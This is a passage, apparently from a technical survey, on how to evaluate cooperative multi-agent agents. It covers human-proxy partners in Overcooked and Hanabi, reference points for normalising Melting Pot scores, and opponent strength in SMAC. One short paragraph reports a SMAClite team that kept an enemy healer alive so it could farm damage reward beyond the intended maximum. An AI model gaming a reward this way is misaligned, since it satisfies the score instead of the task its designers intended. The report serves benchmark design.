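In Counter Circuit, the proxy ranked MEP first and HSP third, while people ranked HSP first and MEP third. A researcher who used the proxy to pick a winner would therefore have picked people's third choice. The proxy did match people in placing COLE fourth and self-play last in both kitchens. Counter Circuit is also one of the two kitchens where clones play poorly with copies of themselves, both in the original study and in Strouse and colleagues' study. One kitchen is not enough to establish that poor clones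 caused the wrong ranking, but designers can easily check how well a clone plays before they use it to judge other agents.

### Situations outside the records

Behavioural cloning fits a model to people's choices in recorded situations, and in other situations the model's choices may bear no relation to what a person would do. If a clone has a 1% chance at each step of making a choice that no person would make, an episode of 400 steps has a 98% chance of containing at least one such choice. Each one can lead to a less familiar situation, where the model's next choice is even less reliable.

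The entrant can also lead the proxy into situations that the recorded play doesn't cover. If the entrant uses a sensible plan that none of the recorded players tried, the proxy has no example to follow, and the entrant loses points for the proxy's mistakes. Those mistakes can also raise the entrant's score, because an agent that has learned to free a stuck proxy earns points for a skill it may rarely need with people.

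Carroll and colleagues tested a program that plans its moves by predicting its partner's. The planner did well when they gave it the proxy's exact policy. When it used the practice clone to predict the proxy, the pair got stuck in loops and the score could fall very low. The two clones were trained on two halves of the same set of games, so even a fairly small difference between the predicted partner and the real one was enough to cause these failures.

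Some human behaviour is missing from the records because the game did not allow it. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a person who dislikes onions and cooks only with tomatoes. An FCP agent ignored this preference and added onions, which produced worthless mixed soups. The original records come from kitchens without tomatoes, so a proxy cloned from them could not have exposed the problem.

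### Human proxies for Hanabi

One response is to collect far more records and then train the clone further. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) did this for Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Players give each other a limited number of hints and try to build five coloured stacks in the right order, for up to 25 points. A team that makes three mistakes scores zero.

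The researchers obtained 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games from the website hanab.live. Even with this much data, cloning alone was not enough. Their two three-player clones, each playing with copies of itself, scored zero in 76% and 66% of games, while none of the recorded three-player teams scored below 2.

To repair the clones, the researchers trained them further by self-play, with a penalty for moving away from human play. In simplified form, the quantity to minimise is

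(1 − λ) × game loss + λ × D(clone, proxy)

The game loss falls as the proxy learns to score more points. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the proxy's action probabilities are from the original clone's. If the clone splits its choice 80–20 between two hints, a proxy that does the same has a divergence of 0, one that splits 50–50 has 0.19, and one that splits 20–80 has 0.83. The weight λ was between 0.1 and 0.3.

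The further training produced four proxies, two for each team size. When playing with copies of themselves, they scored zero in fewer than 0.4% of games and averaged between 20.9 and 23.0 points, compared with about 23 for the recorded players. The penalty was essential. One three-player agent trained with λ set to zero averaged only 6.93 points with two proxies as teammates, while the plain clone it started from averaged 18.92 in the same seat.

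Dizdarević and colleagues checked the proxies' resemblance to people in several ways:

- **Playing with the clones.** The clones scored much better with the proxies than with copies of themselves, which suggests that the proxies had kept the clones' conventions.
- **Predicting human moves.** In games kept out of training, the two-player proxies' most likely action matched the person's 63% of the time, compared with 67% for the clones. With three players, the figures were 44% and 51%.
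- **Habits of play.** When a hint was available, people in two-player games gave one on 47% of turns, and the two proxies did so on 45% and 48%.

The proxies therefore play much better than the clones but match human choices slightly less often. This may be a good trade, because a partner that loses most of its games is a poor test. However, the further training makes the proxies competent in unfamiliar situations without adding evidence of what people do in them. All three checks also rely on the original records or on clones made from them.

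### Why the Hanabi proxies are not public

Entrants to the challenge may train on 3,079 released games, but they cannot download the proxies or the full set of records. They register an evaluation in advance, receive a private key and play a single set of 1,000 games through an online service. The results then go on a public leaderboard.

If the proxies were public, entrants could practise with them until they had learned their particular habits. The researchers' experiments show how much this access could help. They trained an agent as a best response to a clone trained on the released games, and it averaged 19.41 points with the two-player proxies. The same method with a clone trained on the full records averaged 22.59, almost as high as the proxies' average with each other.

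The initial leaderboard gives these average scores:

| Entrant | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning | 21.04 | not tested |
| Best response to a clone of the released games | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| FCP | 14.01 | 11.55 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| Proxies' training method, released games only | 12.76 | 14.03 |
| Self-play | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1, with the conventions described | 9.91 | 14.62 |
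| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.43 | 14.38 |
| Clone of the released games | 2.12 | 3.31 |
| *For reference: proxies with each other* | 22.76 | 20.86 |

Off-Belief Learning, which trains agents to avoid arbitrary conventions, has the highest two-player score even though it uses no human data. The plain clone predicted human moves better than any other scored entrant, yet it came last with both team sizes. Predicting human moves is evidently a different skill from playing well with a human-like partner, so how accurately a proxy predicts moves is limited evidence that it makes a good test partner.

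DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, took part as an entrant, but its results also help show whether a language model could stand in for a person. In the two-player game, it scored zero in at least half its games, even with a written description of the players' conventions. A person from that community would presumably have done much better, so the model would have been a poor substitute. Its narrow lead in the three-player game is less certain than the other results because it played 100 games, while the others played 1,000. Newer models may do better in both games.

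### Which people does a proxy represent?

The recorded Hanabi players all followed the H-Group conventions, a set of strategies that players on hanab.live learn and combine. The proxies therefore represent experienced members of one community. An entrant that plays well with beginners could still do badly with these proxies.

An earlier Hanabi study with real players suggests that the difference matters. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) compared two AI agents with human experts who had each played for more than 500 hours. The researchers gave everyone random usernames and delayed the agents' moves to make them harder to identify. Across all partners, both agents outscored the experts. The agents tended to do better with less experienced players, while the experts had a clear lead when they played with other experts. The groups were small and the error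 bars large, but which teammate was better appeared to depend on the partner's skill.

Dizdarević and colleagues say the ultimate test of their proxies is still to come. It would compare people's scores and experiences when they play with the proxies and when they play with other people.

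## Where do 0 and 1 on the scale come from?

The averages on the Hanabi leaderboard are easy to read because every entrant plays the same game for at most 25 points. Melting Pot has more than 50 worlds, and their rewards are on very different scales. If a good agent earns about 500 points per episode in one world and about 5 in another, the average of its raw returns depends almost entirely on the first. Designers therefore convert each return to a normalised score before averaging:

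normalised score = (raw − low) / (high − low)

Here, raw is the entrant's return, and low and high are two reference returns for the same scenario. An entrant that matches the low reference scores 0, and one that matches the high reference scores 1. Scores can also fall below 0 or rise above 1. If low is 20 and high is 70, a return of 95 gives a score of 1.5 and a return of 10 gives −0.2.

Within one scenario, the choice of references cannot change the order of the entrants, as long as high is above low. It can change the order once the designer averages several scenarios. The gap between two entrants' scores is the gap between their returns divided by (high − low), so a scenario with a narrow range counts for more. In this invented example, low is 0 throughout:

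| | Entrant G | Entrant H |
|---|---|---|
| Return in scenario 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Return in scenario 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Average score if high is 10 in both | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Average score if high is 20 in scenario 1 and 10 in scenario 2 | 0.425 | 0.475 |

G leads until the designer finds a stronger reference agent for scenario 1. H then leads, although neither entrant has changed.

Designers can base 0 and 1 on a random agent and a specially trained exploiter, the worst and best of a set of published agents, the best response to each partner, or the rules of the task.

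### Random agents and exploiters

In Melting Pot 2.0, Agapiou and colleagues used two kinds of agent to mark the ends of the scale. The random agent chooses every action with equal probability. An exploiter trains directly on a single test scenario, including its bots. Each exploiter trained for a billion steps, the same as the agents under test, and learned only from its own return. The learning algorithm was either OPRE, which was designed for worlds with several agents, or ACB, an updated version of the A3C algorithm from the first Melting Pot.

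The random agent was meant as a rough lower bound, since an agent that has learned anything useful should beat it. The exploiter was meant as a rough upper bound. It gets as much training as the other agents, but only with the partners used in the test, so an agent that meets those partners for the first time should not do better.

An exploiter's return is only a lower bound on the best attainable return. A better algorithm or longer training might achieve a higher return, in which case the top of the scale is too low and every entrant's score is too high.

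The exploiter's return is also an estimate of how much the focal agents can earn, which may have little to do with cooperation. For example, in the Clean Up scenario where the bots do almost nothing but clean, an entrant scores 1 by taking as much advantage of them as the exploiter did.

### Scenarios where the references failed

Agapiou and colleagues list 16 scenarios, out of more than 250, in which an exploiter did no better than the random agent. Five are in a repeated rock-paper-scissors game. The ACB exploiter failed there, and the researchers replaced it with an OPRE exploiter that did well. The other 11 include four cooking scenarios, three in a paintball game called King of the Hill and one in Clean Up.

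Leibo and colleagues had run into the same problem in the first version of Melting Pot. They explain that in competitive games such as King of the Hill, an untrained exploiter struggles to learn to beat bots that are strong from the start, and that agents in self-play learn more easily because their opponents begin at the same low level and improve along with them.

The other explanation is selfishness, and Agapiou and colleagues give Clean Up as one example. In the Clean Up scenario they list, four focal agents share the river with three bots that never clean. Each exploiter does best if one of the other three exploiters cleans, but if none of them learns to clean, all four earn very little. Agapiou and colleagues found that only "prosocial" agents, which share their rewards during training, learned to do significantly better than random in Clean Up. Leibo and colleagues had suggested training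 exploiters with shared rewards for games like this, but the exploiters in Melting Pot 2.0 still learned from individual return.

A failed exploiter can make the formula useless. Suppose the random agent earns 10, the exploiter earns 12 and a competent entrant earns 60. The entrant's score is (60 − 10) / (12 − 10) = 25, which would outweigh its results from every other scenario. If the exploiter earns 8 instead, the score is (60 − 10) / (8 − 10) = −25, and better entrants get lower scores.

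Agapiou and colleagues avoided this by giving 1 to whichever agent did best in a scenario and 0 to whichever did worst. These were often the exploiter and the random agent. The drawback is that when an exploiter fails, an ordinary agent scores 1 however badly it plays. The researchers warn that scores look artificially high in these scenarios.

The random agent also sometimes failed as a lower bound. In scenario 0 of Collaborative Cooking, Melting Pot's version of Overcooked, it did better than every other agent. The bots in that scenario cook well, and the random agent mostly stayed out of their way, while the trained agents interfered with them. Because the random agent set the top of the scale, an entrant could score 1 without cooking anything. In two scenarios of Territory, a land-claiming game, the random agent beat some of the trained agents, so a trained agent set the bottom of the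 scale.

### Coins

In the game of Coins, the random agent did come last, but by so much that it distorted all the other scores. Two players collect coins of two colours, and each player owns one colour. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin and loses 2 points whenever the other player takes a coin of its colour. If both players take every coin they can reach, about half the coins go to the wrong player. Each of those coins gives one player 1 point and takes 2 from the other. This net loss of 1 point cancels the point from a correctly collected coin, so both players finish near zero. If both take only their own colour, they finish with large positive scores.

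The random agent's return was a large negative number, probably because it wandered aimlessly and picked up few coins but still lost 2 points each time its partner took a coin of the random agent's colour. On a scale that starts so low, a return near zero is close to the top, so all the trained agents seemed to do well. But Agapiou and colleagues watched them play and found that none had learned to cooperate.

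As an invented example, suppose the random agent earns −50, the best baseline agent earns 0 by taking every coin it can, and two fully cooperative players earn 100 each. One entrant never cooperates and earns −2. Another cooperates some of the time and earns 40.

| Return that scores 0 | Return that scores 1 | Entrant at −2 | Entrant at 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random agent (−50) | Best baseline (0) | 0.96 | 1.80 |
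| Random agent (−50) | Full cooperation (100) | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Both players take everything (0) | Full cooperation (100) | −0.02 | 0.40 |

With the best baseline at the top of the scale, the first entrant scores (−2 + 50) / (0 + 50) = 0.96 and appears to have nearly mastered the game. Moving the top to full cooperation lowers its score to (−2 + 50) / (100 + 50) = 0.32. That is still too high for an agent that never cooperates, because the first third of the scale measures only improvement over wandering at random. If the purpose is to measure cooperation, the bottom of the scale should be the return that agents get without cooperating, as in the last row.

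Setting 0 and 1 requires knowing what both kinds of play would earn. In Coins, the designer can work this out from the rules, or write two simple programs and run them. In Allelopathic Harvest, where sixteen players plant, eat and attack each other, it is much less clear what full cooperation would look like.

### The worst and best of a set of agents

Designers can also skip the special agents and use the lowest and highest returns from a set of ordinary published agents as 0 and 1. This takes little effort and shows whether a new method beats the existing ones, which researchers often want to know. But the scale then depends on which agents are in the set, because adding one can raise the top or lower the bottom, and either change rescales every score.

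Improving an agent that is already in the set has the same effect. A3C came last of the three main algorithms in the first version of Melting Pot, but its successor, ACB, came first in version 2.0. Agapiou and colleagues think this is mainly because they had added PopArt, a component that helps an agent learn when rewards vary widely in size. A change like this can raise the best baseline score, which lowers an entrant's score even if the entrant hasn't changed.

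Designers usually pick the best agent separately for each scenario, so an average of 1 can require more than matching the best single baseline agent. Suppose one baseline agent scores 1.0 in the first of two scenarios and 0.4 in the second, while another scores 0.5 and 1.0. Their averages are 0.70 and 0.75. An entrant that scores 0.9 in both scenarios has a higher average than either baseline but still falls short of 1.

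An average above 1 can also hide poor results, because individual scores have no upper limit. In the 2023 Melting Pot contest, teams submitted agents for four of the worlds. The worst baseline in each scenario scored 0 and the best scored 1, according to the rules published by AIcrowd, which hosted the contest. The organisers averaged a team's scores within each world and then averaged the four results. A team with 3.7 in one world and 0.2 in each of the others would have finished with 1.075, despite doing badly in three of the four worlds.

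The two rounds of averaging also gave some scenarios more weight than others. Of the 22 scenarios that contestants could see in advance, Clean Up had nine and Allelopathic Harvest had three. One scenario in Allelopathic Harvest therefore counted three times as much as one in Clean Up.

The set can even consist of the entrants themselves. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) analysed the contest's data with a statistical model that accepts only values between 0 and 1. It rescaled scores that were already on the baseline scale, so that the lowest value in the data became 0 and the highest became 1. If those values had been −4 and 6, for example, the best baseline would have moved from 1 to (1 + 4) / (6 + 4) = 0.5. The rescaling does no harm inside the model, but a 1 in the paper's charts no longer means a tie with the best baseline.

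### The best response to each partner

For ZSC-Eval, Wang and colleagues use a separate reference for each test partner, namely the approximate best response that they trained with it. As a ratio, their measure is

BR-Prox = R(entrant, partner) / R(best response, partner)

This is the formula for a normalised score with low set to 0. The aim is to keep differences in the partners' ability from affecting the result too much. Here are two entrants with two invented cooks:

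| | Best response | Entrant J | Entrant K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return with a skilled cook | 200 | 140 | 100 |
| Return with a slow cook | 40 | 10 | 40 |
| Average return | 120 | 75 | 70 |
| Average BR-Prox | 1 | 0.475 | 0.75 |

J has the higher average return because it does better with the skilled cook. But with the slow cook, K earns as much as any agent could, while J earns only a quarter of that. K therefore scores much higher on BR-Prox. On this scale, 4 extra points with the slow cook are worth as much as 20 extra points with the skilled one. That makes sense for a researcher who wants to know how well an agent adapts to its partners, but a restaurant that just wants more soup should look at the average return.

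A Melting Pot exploiter is also an approximate best response, since it learns with the partners it will play with. The problem with the exploiters in Clean Up does not arise in Overcooked, because both cooks receive the same reward for each soup. A best response that maximises its own return also maximises the team's.

BR-Prox places 0 at a return of zero, which is a weakness because a useless entrant can still earn points. Suppose a partner can earn 100 points by working alone and 120 when paired with its best response. An entrant that stands in a corner all episode scores 100 / 120 = 0.83. If low were set to the partner's return beside an inactive agent, the idle entrant would score (100 − 100) / (120 − 100) = 0. The ratio is also unsuitable for games like Coins, where returns can be zero or negative.

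It may also be impossible for any entrant to average 1, because each best response suits one partner and the entrant doesn't know which partner it has. In the corridor from the first section, the best responses to X and Y each score 1, while agent A, which has to find out which robot it is facing, has an average BR-Prox of 0.7. An exploiter trained with an even mixture of X and Y would face the same uncertainty. If no agent can average more than 0.7 with that mixture, a perfect exploiter would also average 0.7, and A would score 1 on the exploiter's scale.

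### The limits of the task

The last option is to calculate the lowest and highest possible returns from the rules. These limits do not depend on how any agent was trained, so they do not change when better agents appear. The later Concordia contest for language-model agents used a theoretical range like this.

Hanabi scores range from 0 to 25 points. Off-Belief Learning averaged 21.04 points with the two-player human proxies, which is 0.84 if 25 points counts as 1. If 1 is instead set at 22.76, the proxies' average with each other, the score is 0.92. Some of the 25 points may have been out of reach with those partners, so 0.84 probably understates how well the agent cooperated.

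In a simulated world, the limits take more work to calculate and may be far from anything an agent can achieve. For example, we can calculate an upper limit for Allelopathic Harvest from the rules that Agapiou and colleagues give. There are 348 plants, and at each step an unripe berry ripens with probability 5 × 10⁻⁶ × b, where b is the number of plants of its colour. In the best case, all the plants are the same colour and players eat every berry as soon as it ripens. Each unripe berry then ripens with probability 5 × 10⁻⁶ × 348 = 0.00174 per step, so about 348 × 0.00174 = 0.61 berries ripen per step, or about 1,200 in a 2,000-step episode. Split equally, that is about 76 berries for each of the sixteen players.

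No group of players could get that many berries. The three colours start in equal numbers, so berries at first ripen only a third as fast, and replanting takes time. A theoretical maximum is therefore usually too high, and a trained reference agent's return is usually too low. The best attainable return lies somewhere between them, so reporting both shows readers roughly how uncertain the top of the scale is.

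In a mixed-motive task, cooperation may not produce the highest individual return. Suppose that 100 coins of each colour appear in every episode of the invented Coins game. Two cooperative players earn 100 each. But a player earns 200 by taking all the coins while its partner takes none, and −200 if the roles are reversed. On a scale from −200 to 200, full cooperation scores 0.75, while players who both take everything they can score 0.5. A player can score above 0.75 only by taking advantage of a passive partner. Designers can avoid this by scoring the two players' combined return, which is highest when both cooperate.

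### What a score above 1 means

The same number can be impressive, unremarkable or impossible, depending on the reference at the top of the scale:

| Reference at the top | What 1 means | What a score above 1 suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiter | The entrant equals an agent that trained on the test scenario | The entrant is very good, or the exploiter learned badly |
| Best of a set of published agents | The entrant equals the strongest of those agents in that scenario | The entrant improves on the set, which may have been weak |
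| Best response to the partner | The entrant gets as much from that partner as the trained best response does | The best response was only approximate, or the entrant was lucky |
| Theoretical maximum | The entrant has achieved a perfect result | Somebody has made a mistake |

A true best response can't be beaten on average, so a score reliably above 1 on that scale means that the designer needs a better reference. If the reference is an exploiter, the designer can check it against the returns of other agents. If several ordinary agents that have never played with the bots also get higher returns than the exploiter, the exploiter has probably failed, and a score above 1 is no great achievement.

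### What did 1 mean in the 2023 contest?

The contest's report, *Melting Pot Contest*, describes the scale in two ways. Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024) write in their account of the evaluation that they normalised scores using the best and worst baseline solutions in the Melting Pot 2.0 paper, and that a score above 1.0 beats the best baseline. But in their section on baselines, they write that the worst performer was a random policy and the best performers were exploiters. A reader might assume from the first description that 1.0 was the score of an ordinary agent such as ACB. The second implies that it was the score of an agent trained on the test scenario, which should be much harder to beat.

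AIcrowd's *Evaluation Score Update*, a notice to contestants, explains most of the discrepancy. The organisers wrote that the leaderboard had been using the exploiter's score as the top of the scale and the random agent's as the bottom. They were changing the scale to match Melting Pot 2.0, with 1 for the highest-scoring baseline in each scenario and 0 for the lowest, and would also use the new scale for the final evaluation. They added that the two methods gave the same endpoints for most scenarios. That could be true only if the exploiter and the random agent counted as baselines themselves, so the "best baseline" in most of the scenarios covered by the notice was the exploiter.

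At least two of the 22 public scenarios must have been exceptions, because Agapiou and colleagues reported them among the failures. One is the Clean Up scenario with three bots that never clean, where the exploiter did no better than the random agent. The other is a Territory scenario in which the bots do nothing, where the random agent beat some of the trained agents. There may be more exceptions, since the published list leaves out any scenario where the exploiter beat the random agent but lost to an ordinary one.

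AIcrowd told contestants that the change would act as a scale factor and that it expected no significant change in the ranking. Within a single scenario, the ranking is certain to stay the same if the exploiter had beaten the random agent, but it can change when scores are averaged over several scenarios, as the example of G and H shows. The Clean Up scenario was the most likely to cause problems, because the old method divided by the difference between the exploiter's and the random agent's scores, which were about equal.

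Beating an exploiter in the public scenarios was also less remarkable than it usually is in Melting Pot. Trivedi and colleagues let contestants use those scenarios however they liked, so a team could train with the same bots as the exploiter did. One team tried this but gave up because it slowed training and did not help much.

The final ranking used 51 new scenarios, which contestants could not see. The Melting Pot 2.0 paper predates these scenarios and has no baseline scores for them, so the organisers must have obtained reference returns in some other way. Running the ordinary baseline agents again would have been fairly easy, because the new scenarios took place in the same four worlds and the agents needed no further training. Exploiters would have needed much more computation, because each one learns a single scenario and a full set would have taken 51 billion steps of training.

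Trivedi and colleagues do write that many teams improved on the published benchmark results "measured on the same scenarios", which suggests that they had baseline returns for the contest's scenarios. But their report and its appendix give no reference returns for the 51 new scenarios, and no explanation of whether the organisers trained new exploiters, left exploiters out or reused returns from similar public scenarios. The notice and the rules establish that 1.0 stood for the best baseline in each scenario. How hard 1.0 was to beat depends heavily on whether that baseline had trained on the hidden scenarios, which remains unclear.

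## How strong must a fixed opponent or reference agent be?

A score above 1 means little if the best baseline was weak, and so does a victory over a weak opponent. Both problems have come up in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), probably the most popular benchmark for cooperative reinforcement learning (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019). The entrant, a team of agents that have trained together, fights an army that the game's software is supposed to run. Its score is the win rate, the share of battles in which it destroys the whole enemy army before time runs out. Researchers compare that win rate with those of other algorithms, which serve as reference agents.

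### What the opponent does

SMAC has 14 scenarios. Each of the entrant's agents controls one unit and sees only nearby units. In some scenarios the two armies are identical, and in others the enemy has more units, such as six marines against the entrant's five. A few scenarios require a particular tactic. In 3s_vs_5z, three stalkers, which shoot from a distance, face five zealots, which attack at close range and would win a straight fight. The stalkers have to keep retreating and shooting, which is called kiting. In corridor, six zealots have to block a narrow passage so that 24 small, fast zerglings cannot surround them.

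Samvelyan and colleagues set the game's program to level 7, "very difficult", without explaining their choice, and asked other researchers not to change the level or the map files. They write that, in their experiments, the setting "does significantly impact" how the program handles its soldiers, but the "however" in that sentence makes sense only if the word "not" was left out.

Michalski, Christianos and Albrecht (2023) checked this while building *SMAClite*, a lighter imitation of SMAC that runs without StarCraft II. In three scenarios, they had a team acting at random fight the same battle at different difficulty levels, with the same random numbers each time. The enemies behaved identically, and the rewards agreed to at least ten decimal places. Removing the computer player from the game also changed nothing. They concluded that the game's program never gives the enemy soldiers any orders.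 The soldiers follow a single order in the map file, which sends them to a fixed point, usually where the entrant's team starts, and has them attack anyone they meet on the way.

In those scenarios, then, the "very difficult" setting has no effect. The difficulty comes from the size and make-up of the two armies.

A more recent result seems to conflict with this. In *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs*, Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco (2026) tested teams on three other maps at level 5 because they had found level 5 harder for learning agents than level 7. Both findings could be correct, since the maps differ and a random team may lose too early for a difference to appear. But results vary a good deal between training runs, so two identical opponents could also produce different win rates. Repeating the test with fixed random numbers on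 Pantè and colleagues' maps would show whether the two levels differ there.

### Which battles separate the entrants?

Samvelyan and colleagues published win rates for four learning algorithms. With IQL, each agent learns separately. VDN and QMIX train the agents jointly, by learning how much each one contributes to the team's expected return, and COMA also uses information about the whole battlefield during training. The researchers added a hand-written agent that sends the whole team after the nearest enemy until it dies, then after the next nearest. Here are the win rates, in percent, for seven of the 14 scenarios:

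| Scenario | IQL | COMA | VDN | QMIX | Hand-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s_vs_1sc (two stalkers against one defensive structure) | 100 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 2s3z (equal armies of five) | 75 | 43 | 97 | 99 | 90 |
| 3s5z (equal armies of eight) | 10 | 1 | 84 | 97 | 42 |
| 1c3s5z (equal armies of nine) | 21 | 31 | 91 | 97 | 81 |
| 3s_vs_5z | 45 | 0 | 91 | 87 | 0 |
| MMM2 (ten against twelve, with healers) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 69 | 0 |
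| corridor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average of all 14 | 31.4 | 17.5 | 53.4 | 65.3 | 19.1 |

An opponent is useful for comparing agents only if they beat it at different rates. The first scenario was too easy to separate the four algorithms, and corridor was too hard. The scenario with equal armies of eight did separate them, with win rates from 1% to 97%. Samvelyan and colleagues sorted the scenarios into easy, hard and super hard according to these results, so the labels describe how the algorithms of 2019 performed. The right strength for an opponent therefore depends on which agents are being tested, and an opponent that never changes will eventually be too weak.

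The hand-written agent had a slightly higher average than COMA, which the researchers counted among the state-of-the-art methods, and it did better than both IQL and COMA in three scenarios. It had one unfair advantage, because it could see enemies that the learning agents could not, but it was still a useful reference. If IQL and COMA had been the only reference agents, a new algorithm that won 60% of its battles in 1c3s5z would have appeared to nearly double the best previous result of 31%, even though a few lines of hand-written code could win 81%.

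Win rate is a better score here than the training reward, which counts damage to the enemy. In SMAClite's version of MMM2, one team learned to leave the enemy's healer alive until last. The healer kept restoring the other enemies, so the team could damage them again for more reward. The team averaged 24.63 points, above the intended maximum of about 20.

### Old algorithms with better settings

Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) wrote in *SMACv2* that recent work had achieved near-perfect win rates in most of the scenarios. They cited two sources, neither of which relied on a fundamentally new idea. Yu and colleagues had adapted PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for single agents, into MAPPO. In 2021, Hu and colleagues retuned QMIX, which had already been the strongest algorithm in 2019.

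Hu and colleagues found that much of the improvement that later algorithms were said to make on QMIX came from programming details and settings. When they retuned QMIX to have the same advantages, it did better than those algorithms.

IQL, which represented independent learning, was even weaker. In 2019, it won none of its battles in SMAC's corridor scenario. But in 2020, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues showed that agents could learn separately with PPO and still do well in SMAC. In *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (2022), Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues reviewed published results and gave corridor as a clear example of a scenario that seemed difficult but turned out to be simple for independent learners. IQL's losses could easily have misled a reader into thinking that agents must share information during training to succeed there. The review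 also found that win rates varied widely, even in the easiest scenarios, when training lasted less than two million steps. With longer training, win rates were higher even in the super hard scenarios. A reference agent can therefore look weak simply because its training ended too early.

The results of Pantè and colleagues show how much settings can matter. Their method, VIP, uses a model that watches recordings of a team's battles and chooses what the team should practise next. The underlying learning algorithm is MAPPO with its default settings. They compared VIP with plain MAPPO, also with default settings, and with a series of randomly chosen practice tasks. These are the win rates on three maps that none of the methods had practised on:

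| Map | Plain MAPPO | Random practice tasks | VIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10m_vs_11m | 40% | 49% | 53% |
| 3s_vs_4z | 4% | 0% | 84% |
| 3s5z | 16% | 59% | 76% |

They then reran plain MAPPO with the best known settings for each map. It beat VIP on two maps and did about as well on the third. On 3s_vs_4z, better settings alone must therefore have raised MAPPO's win rate from 4% to roughly 84% or more.

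Pantè and colleagues calculate that the published search for the tuned MAPPO settings covered 3³ × 2⁶ = 1,728 combinations. At 10 million steps each, that comes to about 17 billion steps for a single map, compared with 160 million for VIP's practice tasks. VIP is also meant for cases where nobody knows the test map in advance, so a comparison with default settings is reasonable for their purpose. The comparison with tuned MAPPO instead tests whether VIP produces the strongest available team.

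VIP's result on the map 3s_vs_5z can look stronger than it is. VIP won 34% of its battles at level 7, while every other method in the comparison won none. But two older algorithms, VDN and QMIX, had won 91% and 87% on the same map and level seven years earlier, in 2019.

Tuning one algorithm more than another can make it look better even when the two are equally good. Suppose a randomly chosen setting gives either algorithm a win rate drawn uniformly from 0 to 100%. The best of n settings then has an expected win rate of n / (n + 1), which is 50% for one setting and 90% for nine. If a researcher tries nine settings for a new algorithm and one for the old, the new one will appear 40 points better on average. If both get nine tries, the expected difference is zero.

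### Winning without looking

High win rates in SMAC also required less information than researchers had assumed. Ellis and colleagues trained teams whose agents could not see the battle. Each agent knew only which soldier it controlled and how much time had passed, so it could learn only a schedule of actions.

With MAPPO, these blind teams did as well as normal ones in four scenarios, including 2s3z and 3s5z. In others, such as a battle of 27 marines against 30, they did much worse than normal teams but still won often. Blind teams trained with QMIX did well in MMM2, one of the super hard scenarios. The blind teams failed completely in only four scenarios, including corridor.

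A schedule can work because little changes between battles. The armies always have the same soldiers in the same starting positions, and the enemies always follow the same order, so a team that finds one good sequence of moves can repeat it with little adjustment. The sequence may still involve coordination, such as several soldiers attacking one enemy at a time, but the agents do not need to respond to each other or to the enemy.

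For SMACv2, Ellis and colleagues changed the game to draw each army's soldiers at random from three types, vary the starting positions, and give each type its own sight and attack range. In some battles the enemies start opposite the team, and in others they surround it. Agents can no longer know before a battle which soldier they will control or where it will start.

The blind teams failed to learn a good policy on any of the new maps. Normal teams won roughly half their battles when the armies were equal, but very few when 20 soldiers faced 23. MAPPO performed almost identically to IPPO, in which each agent learns separately, so independent learning remained a strong reference.

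A harder variant tests whether agents can learn from what their teammates do. Only the first agent to spot an enemy can see it during the battle. Its teammates cannot, even at close range, so they have to work out where the enemy is from that agent's behaviour. In battles of six agents against five enemies, teams came close to mastering some maps when every agent could see normally, but struggled to reach even modest win rates under the restriction. The gap between the two win rates measures coordination more directly than a win rate alone, because the enemies are the same in both cases.

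Random armies make it harder to know the highest achievable score. *AIR*, a 2024 paper on how teams explore, notes that some SMACv2 battles are so lopsided that no algorithm could win them all. This probably matters most in the unequal scenarios, because Ellis and colleagues give both sides the same types of soldier and then draw the enemy's extra soldiers at random. If a tenth of the battles are impossible to win, a team that wins 81% of all battles has won 90% of the winnable ones. Nobody knows the actual fraction, so comparing a team with a strong reference agent on the same battles is more informative than measuring its distance from 100%.

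### Varying the opponent

The enemies in SMACv2 start from different places, but their behaviour does not change, so a team can still specialise in beating one kind of opponent. Experiments by Michalski and colleagues suggest how narrow such specialisation can be. They trained teams in SMAClite and then moved them, without further training, to the original SMAC. The enemies were given the same order in both versions, but details such as the timing of attacks and the way soldiers moved around each other differed. The average return fell from 20.25 to 4.48 in corridor and from 20 to 8.96 in 3s5z. Training in SMAClite still helped, since these returns were higher than at the start of training, but fairly small changes to the game removed most of what the teams had gained.

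SMAC-HARD (Deng et al., 2024) changes the enemies' behaviour. Researchers can write new scripts for the enemy army, have the game choose among several at random, or let a second learning team control it. The benchmark also tests the team against scripts it did not meet in training. These held-out opponents serve the same purpose as held-out partners.

Researchers have since used the idea in different ways:

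- *MARPO* (2025) tests a new training method on both SMAC and SMAC-HARD, and reports average win rates over the last two million steps of training.
- *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a mixture of enemy strategies in three scenarios, including 3s_vs_5z.
- *SLICR* (2026) adds enemy teams that have learned to fight and then stopped learning. It also separates the opponents into those that entrants meet in training and those that they meet only in the test.
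- *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the armies and map the same and varies several aspects of the enemies' behaviour, so that a drop in the win rate cannot come from a different army.

Like a score averaged over test partners, a win rate averaged over a mixture of opponents depends on the mix and can hide a kind of opponent that the team rarely beats. It therefore helps to publish a win rate for each kind.

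Stronger opponents also make it more likely that every team scores zero. Pantè and colleagues describe a team that destroyed nearly all its enemies but lost to the last one. Its win rate was 0% but rose to about 80% after more training on the same task. SLICR's results include the number of enemies each team destroys, which would distinguish this team from one that lost immediately. This number is most useful alongside the win rate, since a team could destroy many enemies without ever learning to finish a battle.

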